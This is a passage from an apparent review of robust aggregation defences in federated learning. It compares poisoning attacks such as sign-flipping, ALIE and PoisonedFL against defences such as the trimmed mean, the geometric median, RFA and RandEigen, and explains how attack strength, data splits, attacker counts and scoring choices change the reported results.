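Averaging loses its advantage abruptly when the malicious clients' combined update outweighs the honest clients'. In the test of Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues, three clients in ten flipped signs at strength 3, which is past that point, and the accuracy of averaging fell to 10.00%. Full negation at strengths of 10 or more had the same effect in the tests of Ergisi and colleagues, whether or not the data were uneven.

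ALIE can reverse the average without using large vectors, but only if the honest updates are spread widely enough. In the ten-client example, ALIE at $z=2$ gives an average of 0.76 in set A and −0.2 in set B, where the honest updates are more spread out.

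## Attacks adapted to the defence

In three of the five standard attacks (full negation, mimicry and ALIE), every malicious client sends the same vector. A server could withstand all three by deleting duplicate updates, but this would fail if the attackers added a little noise to each copy. A more elaborate defence can also rely on this duplication without its designers noticing. PRODIGY, for example, gives identical updates a score of zero, so part of its success against ALIE may depend on the malicious updates being identical.

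The main objection to a fixed set of attacks is that designers know them in advance and can adjust a rule until it passes, whereas a real attacker can study the finished rule and choose an attack to suit it. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) say in *Decoding FL Defenses* that researchers have no guidelines for evaluating these defences, and that subtle flaws in their experiments create a false sense of security.

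*Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) proposes a defence called FedTether, which leaves an update unchanged if its outlier score is below a threshold. Under ALIE, with 30% of 50 clients malicious, FedTether performed about as well as plain averaging and the rival defences did worse, so this test gave no evidence that the server needed a defence. The paper describes its attacks as non-adaptive and says that an attacker who knew the rule would keep its score under the threshold. It argues that the way the score is designed limits the damage, but its analysis covers only a client acting alone and leaves colluding attackers to future work.

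### Attacks designed for a particular rule

*Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) classifies attackers by whether they see the honest updates and whether they know the server's rule. It presents attacks designed for Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan, the trimmed mean and the median, and others for attackers who do not know which rule they face. In one CIFAR-10 test where the attackers could not see the honest updates, ALIE reduced accuracy by 30.0%. The new attacks reduced it by 45.6% when the attackers knew the rule and by 44.5% when they did not, so keeping the rule secret would have protected the server very little.

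They then applied the same method to their own defence, divide-and-conquer (DnC), which finds the direction along which the updates vary most and discards those furthest along it. On CIFAR-10 with one network, the largest loss of accuracy under any attack was 36.8% for the older rules and 6.1% for DnC. With another network, the figures were 32.5% and 6.3%. In both cases, the attack they had designed against DnC harmed it most, so testing with existing attacks alone would have overstated its robustness. DnC's guarantee assumes that honest clients draw from the same data. On FEMNIST, where they do not, its clear advantage over the older rules appeared when the attackers could not see the honest updates.

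Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) gave the attacker much less information in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*. Their attack, PoisonedFL, uses fake clients that receive only the shared model the server sends to every participant. The attacker knows nothing about the defence or honest clients' data and updates, but adjusts the attack's strength during training according to whether earlier rounds had the intended effect. They tested it on five datasets against eight defences: Multi-Krum, the median, the trimmed mean, FLTrust, a limit on update length, a method that trains several models and takes a vote, and two others that filter or detect malicious clients. In many cases the model ended up guessing at random. PoisonedFL usually caused more errors than older attacks, even when the attackers in those had access to every honest client's model.

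Measurements by Xie, Fang and Gong also suggest why older attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is. On MNIST with the trimmed mean and one fake client for every five genuine ones, an older attack caused many errors for roughly the first 1,000 rounds. After that, its malicious updates in successive rounds increasingly cancelled one another, and the final model was accurate. The final accuracy alone would have made it seem that the trimmed mean had stopped the attack. The researchers also designed a defence specifically against PoisonedFL, then got past it by changing the attack slightly, with little loss of effect.

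### Disguising a standard attack

*Poisoning with A Pill* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2024; presented at AAAI in January 2026) describes a method that confines existing attacks, including sign-flipping, to a small part of the network and leaves the rest of the update looking normal. The attackers control a fifth of the clients and use only those clients' data to estimate an honest update. The table gives the accuracy on Fashion-MNIST with 50 clients that hold similar data.

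| Rule | No attack | Ordinary sign-flipping | Disguised sign-flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 89.1% | 5.7% | 33.3% |
| Multi-Krum | 89.5% | 89.2% | 23.6% |
| Bulyan | 89.5% | 87.4% | 62.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 87.7% | 86.4% | 47.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 89.4% | 88.4% | 68.6% |
| FLDetector | 88.5% | 88.2% | 35.4% |
| FLTrust | 89.3% | 88.6% | 88.5% |

Every defence lost about two points or less under ordinary sign-flipping, which would normally count as a pass. Under the disguised version, five of the six defences lost between 21 and 66 points. Only the plain average, which has no filter to evade, lost less under the disguised version than under the ordinary one.

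The ordinary attack was probably easy to filter out. With a fifth of the clients malicious, flipped updates can reverse a plain average only if they are more than four times as long as honest ones, and updates of that length stand out. Flipped updates of normal length might have been harder to reject, so the table may overstate how much the disguise adds.

FLTrust withstood disguised sign-flipping here, but another disguised attack cut its accuracy to 42.4%. On CIFAR-10, disguised sign-flipping cut FLTrust's accuracy from about 52% to 12%. DnC, whose designers had attacked it themselves, held up best on CIFAR-10. It reached 56% without an attack and 46% to 49% under the four disguised attacks when clients held similar data. The damage also depends heavily on the fraction of malicious clients. With 10% of clients malicious instead of 20%, Multi-Krum kept 83.8% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST under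 disguised sign-flipping. Guo and colleagues also built a defence with full knowledge of their own attack method, but it did not stop the attack.

*Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), from the same conference, makes a more general argument about the many defences that use the clients' updates to define a trusted region and accept whatever lies inside it. Some of these defences draw a hard boundary around the region and others a gradual one. Zhao and colleagues designed an attack that adapts to the boundary, so that its updates look harmless but still damage the model. They tested it on standard datasets against mainstream defences and concluded that it is a serious threat to all three types of boundary they distinguish. ALIE exploits the same weakness with a fixed formula, whereas this attack searches for a harmful update that the particular defence will accept.

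### The query experiment with Muon

Malinovsky and colleagues measure this gap most directly. Their original experiments compared plain averaging with RFA, the geometric median after bucketing in pairs, using ordinary gradient steps, fixed-length steps and Muon. They tested each type of step without an attack, under full negation at strengths 0.1 and 1, and under mimicry. Plain averaging matched or beat RFA in all twelve combinations. Under full negation at strength 1, it led by 9.9 to 11.5 points across the three types of step.

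A reader going by these twelve results would choose plain averaging, which offers no protection. The results provide little evidence about security because the attacks were too weak to reverse the average. Plain averaging is therefore a useful control. If it does well against a set of attacks, those attacks are too weak to show that a defence works or to rank the other rules.

The twelve combinations also left out the study's two attacks that shift the honest mean by a multiple of the honest updates' spread. One is ALIE at a very low strength. The other is a stronger relative that the study calls "adaptive directional", although it uses no information about the server's rule. It cut the accuracy of Muon with RFA from 88.0% to 74.0%, a larger drop than full negation or mimicry caused. The study did not run this attack against averaging in that comparison.

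The query experiment used stronger attacks. Malinovsky and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 image network with Muon for 500 rounds. Twenty honest clients held the same data in every run, and the server also received five other messages. In the runs without an attack, these were copies of the honest mean. In the attacked runs, the attackers saw the honest updates, tried four ready-made messages on RFA in each round, and sent the one that turned RFA's output furthest against the honest mean. One of the four was full negation at strength 5, and the other three were much stronger versions of the directional attack.

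| Rule | No attack | Attack chosen after four queries to RFA |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 88.7% | 10.0% |
| RFA | 88.1% | 36.5% |

Each figure is the mean of six runs. Averaging ended at random guessing, and RFA lost 27.0 points less (95% confidence interval 20.3 to 33.8). The attackers used the same procedure against both rules and always queried RFA, so they chose messages to hurt RFA but still did more harm to averaging. This is good evidence that RFA offers protection, which the mild attacks had hidden. But RFA had kept between 78% and 84% accuracy under that fixed set of mild attacks, so they had also greatly overstated its accuracy. Malinovsky and colleagues say that RFA's remaining drop of 51.7 points rules out any general claim of security.

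The experiment does not show how much of the damage came from the queries. In other runs with the same network, the same number of honest clients and Muon with RFA, a directional attack at a fixed strength of 3 left 30.4% accuracy, slightly less than the query attack did. In another test, which scored each run at its best checkpoint, a fixed strength of 1 reduced accuracy to 19.4% with averaging and 34.8% with RFA. Results for RFA varied by six or seven points between runs, so the queries added no measurable harm. One reason may be that the message that does the most damage in one round does not necessarily do the most over 500.

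The order of the two rules therefore reversed mainly because the attacks were stronger, and adding one strong fixed attack to the original set would have shown this. The queries are still useful because the attackers did not have to guess in advance which message would hurt RFA. The search covered only four candidates, and Malinovsky and colleagues do not present the result as the worst an attacker could do.

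### The same problem with adversarial examples

Researchers who study adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a classifier fail, have faced the same difficulty. A single weak attack can miss a harmful alteration, so they combined attacks into fixed ensembles. The best known is AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks that the public ranking RobustBench uses to compare models. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object that a high score may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack, and that AutoAttack gives no way to tell which. They select attacks from a larger pool to fit a chosen computing budget and measure how far the selection falls short of the whole pool. For one common measure of the size of an alteration, their selection matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defences with 4,000 queries to the model, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. The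 pool still contains only known attacks, so researchers also write new attacks for individual defences. A defence should pass a fixed ensemble before they do this.

### The designers' reply

Designers of robust aggregators can answer that their case does not rest on the tests. They prove that a rule limits the damage from every possible attacker, and the experiments only illustrate the proof. The usual guarantee is the definition of robustness that Karimireddy and colleagues gave. A rule that combines the vectors $z_i$ into an output $\hat z$ is $(\delta, c)$-robust if, whatever the malicious vectors are,

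$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat z - \bar z\rVert^2 \le c\,\delta\,\rho^2,$$

where $\bar z$ is the honest mean and $\rho^2$ limits the average squared distance between two honest vectors. Many versions also require the rule to work without being told $\rho$. Malinovsky and colleagues use a version without squares, $\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat z-\bar z\rVert\le c\,\delta\,r$, in which $r$ is the average distance between two honest vectors.

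The geometric median shows how a proof can cover attacks that nobody has invented. By definition, the geometric median has the smallest total distance to all the vectors, so its total is no larger than that of the honest mean. Applying the triangle inequality to the honest and malicious vectors separately then gives, for $H$ honest and $M$ malicious clients,

$$(H-M)\,\lVert\hat z-\bar z\rVert \le 2\sum_{i\ \text{honest}}\lVert z_i-\bar z\rVert .$$

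The malicious vectors have dropped out of the formula. Attackers can query the rule as often as they like without exceeding this limit.

The limit can still be too large to be useful. In set A of the ten-client example, the honest distances from the mean add up to 2.4 and $H-M$ is 4, so the median may miss the honest mean of 1.0 by up to 1.2. In set B the distances add up to 12, so the limit is 6. Neither limit guarantees that the model moves in the right direction. Both limits are also loose, since three malicious values can move the median by at most 0.3 in set A and 1.5 in set B, though a shift of 1.5 is enough to reverse the step in set B.

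Under the version without squares, the exact geometric median achieves $c\delta = 2(1-\delta)/(1-2\delta)$. With a fifth of the clients malicious, as in the query experiment, this factor is 8/3, so the server's error may be up to about 2.7 times the average distance between two honest updates. Malinovsky and colleagues show that no rule can bring the factor below one half in general, however few clients are malicious. Under the squared version, the permitted error can shrink to zero along with the malicious fraction.

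A guarantee about one round has to lead to a guarantee about training, and that step adds further assumptions. The convergence theorem of Malinovsky and colleagues assumes that the error function is smooth and that the noise in each gradient has a limited variance. It also assumes a limit $\zeta$ on the average distance between an honest client's gradient and the mean gradient. If part of the disagreement grows with the length of the mean gradient, that part must stay below 3/32 of the length when $\delta = 0.2$. Even with endless training and no noise, the theorem still allows a remaining gradient of

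$$4\,c\,\delta\,\zeta \approx 10.7\,\zeta .$$

If the clients' data differ widely, an untrained model may already satisfy this limit. Some remaining error is unavoidable because of the heterogeneity lower bound, but nobody has shown that it must be this large. The theorem's limit applies to the average over all rounds, or to a round picked at random, but not to the final model, which is the one people use.

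The deployed rule may also differ from the one in the proof. Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median do not meet the squared definition without further conditions. Their bucketed versions meet it, within limits on the malicious fraction, the bucket size and the number of parameters. The proof for centred clipping bases the clipping distance on the honest spread, which a real server does not know. In their experiments, Malinovsky and colleagues approximated the geometric median in eight steps using ordinary distance, whereas the factor of 8/3 applies to an exact median under a different measure of distance, which suits Muon but can take a lot of computation. They say their experiments on neural networks do not verify the theorem's assumptions or measure its constants.

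Limiting the change in a model's parameters also does not guarantee its accuracy, because, as Xie, Fang and Gong point out, a limited change can still cause a large rise in errors. They also discuss defences that guarantee a minimum accuracy directly, such as the voting method in their tests, but that minimum falls to zero once a moderate number of clients are malicious. An attacker who can create fake clients can easily reach that number.

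### An aggregator with a strong guarantee

Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, give one of the strongest versions of the designers' reply. They compare a rule's error with the largest standard deviation of the honest updates in any direction. For the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median, the permitted error grows with the square root of the number of parameters $d$, a factor of about 500 for the small image network in their tests and about 11,600 for BERT, a language model. For the rules they call strong, the permitted error does not depend on $d$.

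Earlier strong rules were too slow for large models because their running time grew at least with the square of $d$. The running time of RandEigen, a rule by Lee and colleagues, grows almost in proportion to $d$ because it first compresses each update to a few hundred or thousand numbers. It then repeatedly finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes updates at random, with those far out in that direction most likely to be removed. It stops when the largest variance settles, whereas older rules needed a threshold estimated from clean updates.

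The central theorem limits the expected error to $\beta$ standard deviations, with

$$\beta=\sqrt{20}\left(\frac{2}{\varepsilon}+2\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ here is the malicious fraction. It applies when $\varepsilon$ is at most 1/12 and the honest updates are stable, meaning roughly that removing up to $5\varepsilon$ of them hardly moves their mean. At $\varepsilon=1/12$, $\beta$ is about 116, and at 5% it is about 188. The limit gets looser as the number of attackers falls, which must be a feature of the proof, since fewer attackers cannot do more harm. An error of 116 standard deviations could reverse the direction of a step unless the honest mean is longer still. "Strong" therefore describes how the limit behaves as models grow, and the constant itself is large.

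In their main experiments, Lee and colleagues tested with up to 20% of clients malicious, more than twice the limit proven in the theorem, and they report similar results up to 33%. The table gives accuracy under HiDRA, an attack aimed at strong aggregators, with 20 of 100 clients malicious.

| Rule | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | 94.5% | 81.1% |
| Plain average | 10.0% | 8.8% |
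| Filtering (older strong rule) | 9.8% | 10.1% |
| No-regret (older strong rule) | 10.0% | 10.5% |
| RandEigen | 93.4% | 76.8% |

The two older rules come with proofs that cover every attacker, yet neither did better than plain averaging. To fit the computation into memory, their implementers split each update into blocks of 1,000 numbers and filtered each block separately. The proofs don't cover these split versions, and HiDRA defeats them. The designers' reply therefore holds only if the server runs the rule in the proof, with no more attackers than the proof allows.

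RandEigen does not need the split, and its result against HiDRA is a clear improvement. But HiDRA was adapted to the older rules and their fixed thresholds, so against RandEigen it works much like a standard attack. Lee and colleagues' theory allows for a fully adaptive attacker who knows everything except the server's random choices, but the other attacks in their federated tests are non-adaptive. They also warn that an attacker might achieve its aim over a whole training run without biasing any single step much. Their federated tests do not include ALIE or PoisonedFL, which both rely on pushes that add up over many rounds.

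## Test settings that change the result

A defence can pass or fail against the same named attack depending on the attack's strength, the number of clients, the data split and the training schedule. Papers rarely use the same settings, so their results often differ for reasons that have little to do with the defence.

### Attack strength

Full negation and ALIE both need a multiplier, and the most harmful value depends on the server's rule, so some researchers let the simulated attackers search for it. In Allouah and colleagues' tests of both attacks, the attackers tried a range of multipliers on the server's actual rule in every round and sent the vector that moved the rule's output farthest from the honest mean. The experiments in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* also use a line search, which tries a series of values and keeps the most harmful.

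A searched attack can be severe even when only one client is malicious. Allouah and colleagues gave each of ten honest clients only one or two MNIST digits and added one malicious client running full negation. With nearest-neighbour mixing applied first, both the trimmed mean and the geometric median stayed near 10% accuracy throughout training. With plain averaging, that attacker would need a strength above 10 to reverse the step.

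However, searching over attack strengths does not guarantee finding the worst attack. Against plain averaging, a stronger attack always does more harm, so the search returns the largest strength in its range. In the ten-client example, the error of the average is 0.6 at strength 1 and 3.3 at strength 10. A paper that calls its attack "optimised" without giving the range omits the most important detail of the search.

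The search also measures only the distance from the honest mean, not the direction. In set B of the example, the honest mean is 1.0. If the three attackers send −1, the median is −0.5 and the model moves backwards. If they send 3, the median is 2.5 and the model moves too far in the right direction. Both results are 1.5 from the honest mean, so the search rates them as equally harmful. It also measures harm only one round ahead. In the query experiment by Malinovsky and colleagues, choosing the most harmful message in each round did no more damage over 500 rounds than a strong fixed attack.

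### Malicious fraction

*From Inexact Gradients* trains a simple classifier on MNIST with 40 honest clients and 1, 5, 10 or 20 malicious ones running ALIE. The server uses a rule closely related to centred clipping. The table shows how much of the initial error remains when ordinary gradient descent stops improving.

| Data split | 1 of 41 malicious | 5 of 45 | 10 of 50 | 20 of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
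| Same mixture on every client | 0.35% | 7.7% | 29% | Worse than at the start |
| α = 5 | 1.6% | 24% | 88% | Worse than at the start |
| α = 1 | 4.6% | 87% | Worse than at the start | Worse than at the start |
| α = 0.1 | 47% | Worse than at the start | Worse than at the start | Worse than at the start |

At α = 1, going from one attacker to five makes a mostly successful defence nearly useless. The last column reflects the choice of rule as well as the attack. The bound on this rule's error is proportional to $f/(n-3f)$, where $f$ is the number of malicious clients among $n$, so the guarantee disappears when a third of the clients are malicious. The trimmed mean and the geometric median have guarantees up to a malicious share of one half.

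One extra attacker can change a test's result. On MNIST with 15 clients and α = 0.1, Allouah and colleagues compared several fixed limits on the length of an update. Of these, a limit of 2 gave the best worst-case accuracy with three malicious clients, but its accuracy fell below 50% with four.

The fraction of attackers also determines whether a test shows an improvement. With ten honest clients and α = 0.5, the adaptive clipping method ARC made little difference against up to three attackers. Against seven attackers, the trimmed mean and the geometric median stayed above 80% with ARC and fell below 40% without it.

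### What data the malicious clients hold

Some simulations divide the whole dataset among the honest clients, as Allouah and colleagues did. Others divide it among all the clients, so making a client malicious also removes its data from honest training, and no aggregation rule can recover that data. The attack-free run therefore needs the same honest data as the attacked run. Otherwise, the comparison mixes the effect of the attack with the effect of losing data.

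The tests with relabelled circles in *Federated Art Chase* showed that the effect of label-flipping depends as much on the attackers' share of each class as on the number of attackers.

The method used to divide data unevenly among clients also affects the result. In *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2023) compared the Dirichlet split with another common method, which they call FCJ after the initials of three researchers who used it. FCJ sorts the clients into as many groups as there are classes and gives all the clients in a group the same mixture, with a different mixture for each group. With 100 clients and ten classes, an honest client has about nine others like it. A Dirichlet split gives every client its own mixture. The trimmed mean looked more robust under FCJ on both Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, probably because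 honest clients with unusual data had others like them. Two papers can therefore both describe their data as non-IID but run very different tests.

### One local step or many

Many tests of defences use one gradient per client per round instead of the several local steps of federated averaging, because this simplifies the theory. Khan and colleagues found that about 40% of the 50 defence papers they reviewed did so.

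Khan and colleagues' main example is an attack on the trimmed mean that pushes each coordinate against the sign of the honest mean. The FedRecover paper, which proposes a defence, had tested this attack on MNIST with one gradient per round, a very small learning rate and 2,000 rounds. The attack cut the accuracy of the trimmed mean from 96% to 81%. Khan and colleagues used several local steps and tuned the settings, and training took only 50 rounds. With 20% of clients malicious, the attack cut accuracy from 98.7% to 96.7%. They explain that faster training gives the attacker fewer rounds to do damage. Several settings differed between the two tests, so the gap does not measure the effect of local steps alone.

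More local steps can also help the attacker. In the sign-flipping experiment by Li, Ngai and Voigt, 50 local steps per round reduced the accuracy of plain averaging to the level of guessing. The different server rules could explain the two findings. A plain average passes on the enlarged malicious updates in full, whereas a trimmed mean drops extreme values, so with a trimmed mean the benefit of shorter training can outweigh the harm from larger updates.

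### Settings chosen before the attack

Researchers usually tune the learning rate in runs without attackers and keep it when the attack starts. This is reasonable, since a real server cannot tune against an unknown attack, but it can favour methods that are fast but fail easily under attack. *From Inexact Gradients* compares ordinary gradient descent with an accelerated method that also uses an approximation of the clients' error on the server. At α = 0.1 without attackers, the accelerated method reached the target error in 187 rounds, while gradient descent needed 3,099. With one attacker among 41 clients, gradient descent still removed about half of the initial error, but the accelerated method ended with a larger error than it started with. The learning rate is probably not the only cause, because the paper's theory predicts that acceleration tolerates fewer malicious clients. But in another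 set of runs, the researchers had to halve the accelerated method's learning rate to keep it stable.

Results are even more sensitive to the clipping limit. Allouah and colleagues tried limits of 0.02, 0.2, 2 and 20 on MNIST. With three malicious clients among 15, a limit of 2 was best at α = 0.1, but on the most uneven split its accuracy dropped sharply and 20 worked better. No single limit worked in every setting, and a server with access to neither the data nor the attack cannot determine which one to use.

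Clipping can also change which aggregation rule looks best. On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.075, with one attacker among 17, the coordinate-wise median was the worst of four rules without clipping, at 13.7%. With ARC it was the best, at 62.7%, although the other three were within three points of it. Allouah and colleagues report that several earlier papers, including *Fixing by Mixing*, clipped updates before aggregation without a formal explanation, and that the practical success of robust rules partly depended on this clipping. Differences between rules tested in separate papers may therefore be partly due to clipping.

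The starting weights can also change the result. ARC keeps the server's step no longer than the longest honest update, so a model that starts with small gradients cannot move far in an early round. Allouah and colleagues tested this on MNIST with one attacker and ten honest clients, multiplying the usual starting weights by factors from 1 to 5. At a factor of 1 on the most uneven data split, ARC raised accuracy by about 70 points. Its advantage shrank as the factor grew, and at 5 accuracy was around 10% with or without ARC. Training without attackers did about as badly at that factor, so the starting weights alone were enough to make training fail.

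### What the server knows about the attackers

Krum, the trimmed mean, nearest-neighbour mixing and ARC all need the number of malicious clients, or an upper limit on it. Most simulations give the server the true number, which a real server would not know.

The ten-client example shows how much error a wrong attacker count can cause. In set A, suppose the three malicious clients each send −4, and the server uses a trimmed mean set for $f$ attackers, which drops the $f$ lowest and $f$ highest values.

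| Attackers the server expects | Values it averages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4, −4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 | −0.33 |
| 2 | −4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | 0 |
| 3 (correct) | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.7 |

Setting the server's assumed number of attackers one too low stops training, and setting it two too low reverses training. Setting it one too high does no harm here, but it does in a real model with uneven data, because the server discards more honest values, including those from clients that hold a rare class.

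FedRecover needs even more information, because the server must first identify the malicious clients. It then repairs the poisoned model by using stored updates to estimate what training would have produced without them. Khan and colleagues tested it on the handwriting dataset FEMNIST with 300 clients, 60 of them malicious. Training on the honest clients alone could reach 82% accuracy. When the detector missed a tenth of the malicious clients and wrongly excluded a tenth of the honest ones, the repaired model reached 74%. When it got half of each group wrong, the repaired model reached 59%, only two points above the poisoned model. In these runs, undetected clients could attack again during the repair, which can't happen in a test with perfect detection.

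### Seeds and scoring

Results under attack vary more between runs than ordinary training results, so a few seeds may not be enough to compare two aggregation rules. On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.2, with one attacker and no clipping, Allouah and colleagues measured worst-case accuracies of 43.4% for the coordinate-wise median and 41.2% for the geometric median, with standard deviations over five seeds of 4.2 and 3.5 points. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the 2.2-point gap is about 2.4 points, so the coordinate-wise median's lead could easily be due to chance. Confirming that gap would take about 25 seeds. With adaptive clipping (ARC), the gap was 2.4 points and the standard deviations were 1 point or less, so five seeds were enough to tell the two rules apart.

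Papers also disagree on which rounds to score. Allouah and colleagues score each run at its peak, which hides a later collapse. For each of the last 10% of rounds, Chen and colleagues measure how far the poisoned model's accuracy falls below that of a model trained without the attack, then report the mean and standard deviation of the difference. A model that swings up and down would have a large standard deviation, whereas a single figure from the last round could hide the swings.

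Average accuracy over all classes can hide a large loss in one class. In the full-negation test by Malinovsky and colleagues, the worst class lost far more accuracy than the average. Khan and colleagues' longer survey, *Decoding FL Defenses*, lists unfair metrics among six common pitfalls. It also separates the accuracy of the shared model from that of models adapted to individual clients, since a good result on one may not carry over to the other.

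### The case that simulated attackers are too strong

Critics of attack research argue that most simulations give the attacker powers that nobody would have in a deployed system. The argument depends on the type of system. Cross-device training involves thousands to billions of phones or similar devices, and the server samples a few of them in each round. Cross-silo training involves up to about a hundred organisations, such as banks or hospitals, and usually all of them take part in every round.

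Random client sampling is the main obstacle for attackers in cross-device training. Chen and colleagues calculate that when 10 of 100 clients are sampled per round, an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four malicious clients into a round. An attacker who controls ten would get four or more into the same round less than 1% of the time. Simulations that fix four attackers among ten clients assume this rare event happens in every round.

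Their second calculation is less convincing because it considers only one particular client. A client with a one-in-ten chance of selection has only a 0.001% chance of taking part in five given rounds in a row, but an attacker with ten such clients needs only one of them in each round. The attacker would have at least one client in about 67% of rounds, and in all of five given rounds about 13% of the time, so sampling weakens a persistent attack but does not make it impossible.

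Chen and colleagues tested attacks under conditions they consider practical. Malicious clients made up 1% to 10% of the total and saw only one another's past updates. The simulation included slow devices and failed connections, and the data covered images, text and tables. They concluded that idealised tests often overstate the risk. In the practical tests, attacks were less stable and depended more on the dataset. Several that had looked consistently strong lost their effect or visibly harmed the model's performance on its main task.

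These tests used plain averaging with no defence, because that is what most operators run. Of the 14 software platforms Chen and colleagues examined, 11 listed no protection against malicious clients. The results are therefore more useful for judging the danger to existing systems than for choosing a defence. The tests also used a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9, which makes clients' data much more alike than the 0.1 used in many defence tests, so in that respect the practical setting was easier for the server.

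*Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), by Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, questioned how much of a threat attacks pose to production systems. It reports that data poisoning, which includes label-flipping, had a negligible effect on cross-silo training, whether the malicious clients were concentrated in a few organisations or spread evenly. The number of clients sampled per round also made no noticeable difference, except when attackers sent manipulated updates to a server that used plain averaging. This gives some reassurance about small simulations that use a robust rule. The paper also argues that the largest services, such as Google's keyboard and Apple's Siri, are hard to poison because an attacker would have to control so many devices. If 20% of clients were malicious, as tests usually assume, an attack on a system with a million users would require 200,000 phones.

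### The case that test set-ups flatter defences

Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 defence papers and found that nearly 40% tested only simple attacks: random noise, label-flipping, sign-flipping or bit-flipping. Close to half gave every client the same mixture of data. About 30% based most of their conclusions on MNIST alone, and only about a fifth used FEMNIST, in which clients differ because their data come from different real writers.

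They then measured how the choice of dataset affects the result. Each run used the trimmed mean, the attack designed for it, several local steps and 20% malicious clients.

| Dataset | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.7% | 96.7% |
| FEMNIST | 82% | 65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82% | 50% |

The trimmed mean looks secure on MNIST but clearly fails on CIFAR-10. The attackers in these runs saw only the data of the clients they controlled, so the damage did not depend on seeing honest updates, which Chen and colleagues consider unrealistic. The damage did require control of 20% of the clients, a share that Khan and colleagues call unreasonable in practice but used to match earlier work.

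FedRecover's results also depend on the dataset and how the data is split. On MNIST it raised a poisoned model's accuracy from 80% to 91%, one point below what honest clients could achieve. The gap was 11 points on FEMNIST and 19 on CIFAR-10. Khan and colleagues also tried five ways of splitting the data, and in three of them the repaired model was slightly less accurate than the poisoned one. They could not get the original FedRecover code, so they wrote their own version, which matched the published results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

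*Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity* says that researchers have put much more work into defences than into realistic attacks on uneven data. It recalibrates known attacks for such data, because the existing versions may make defences seem more secure than they are.

The two criticisms, that attacks assume too much knowledge and that defences rest on oversimplified set-ups, are compatible. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr co-wrote papers on both sides, and *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) makes both points. A typical test with 20% attackers on evenly split MNIST has an implausibly powerful attacker and an implausibly easy task, and these two errors do not cancel out predictably.

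The attacker in a test should match the claim being tested. A designer who says a rule withstands any minority of malicious clients should test it against attackers who see everything, because the claim covers them. An operator estimating the risk to a phone keyboard should test with sampled clients, a small malicious fraction and realistic data. A small group of hospitals is a harder case than the keyboard, because every hospital takes part in every round and one malicious hospital among five makes up 20% of the clients.

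### What to report

A paper that uses the standard attacks should give readers at least the following:

- The formula and strength of each attack, and for a searched strength, the range and the quantity the search maximised. Against plain averaging, the search always returns the top of the range.
- The numbers of honest and malicious clients, with results for several fractions. A clipping limit that was the best fixed choice with 3 attackers among 15 failed with 4.
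- The method of splitting the data and the share held by malicious clients. The trimmed mean looked stronger under FCJ than under a Dirichlet split.
- The number of local steps and rounds. An attack on the trimmed mean cost 15 points on MNIST in one schedule and 2 in another.
- Whether tuning took place with attackers present, including any clipping. The fastest method without attackers ended worse than it started with one attacker in 41.
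- The number of attackers the server expected. In the ten-client example, expecting two instead of three cut the trimmed mean from 0.7 to 0.
- The seeds, the standard deviation and the rounds scored, along with worst-class accuracy. A 2.2-point gap between two medians would have needed about 25 seeds to confirm.
- What the attackers can see and whether the server samples clients. With 10 malicious clients in 100, four or more appear together in fewer than 1% of rounds of ten.
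- Results on at least one dataset harder than MNIST. The same attack cost the trimmed mean 2 points there and 32 on CIFAR-10.
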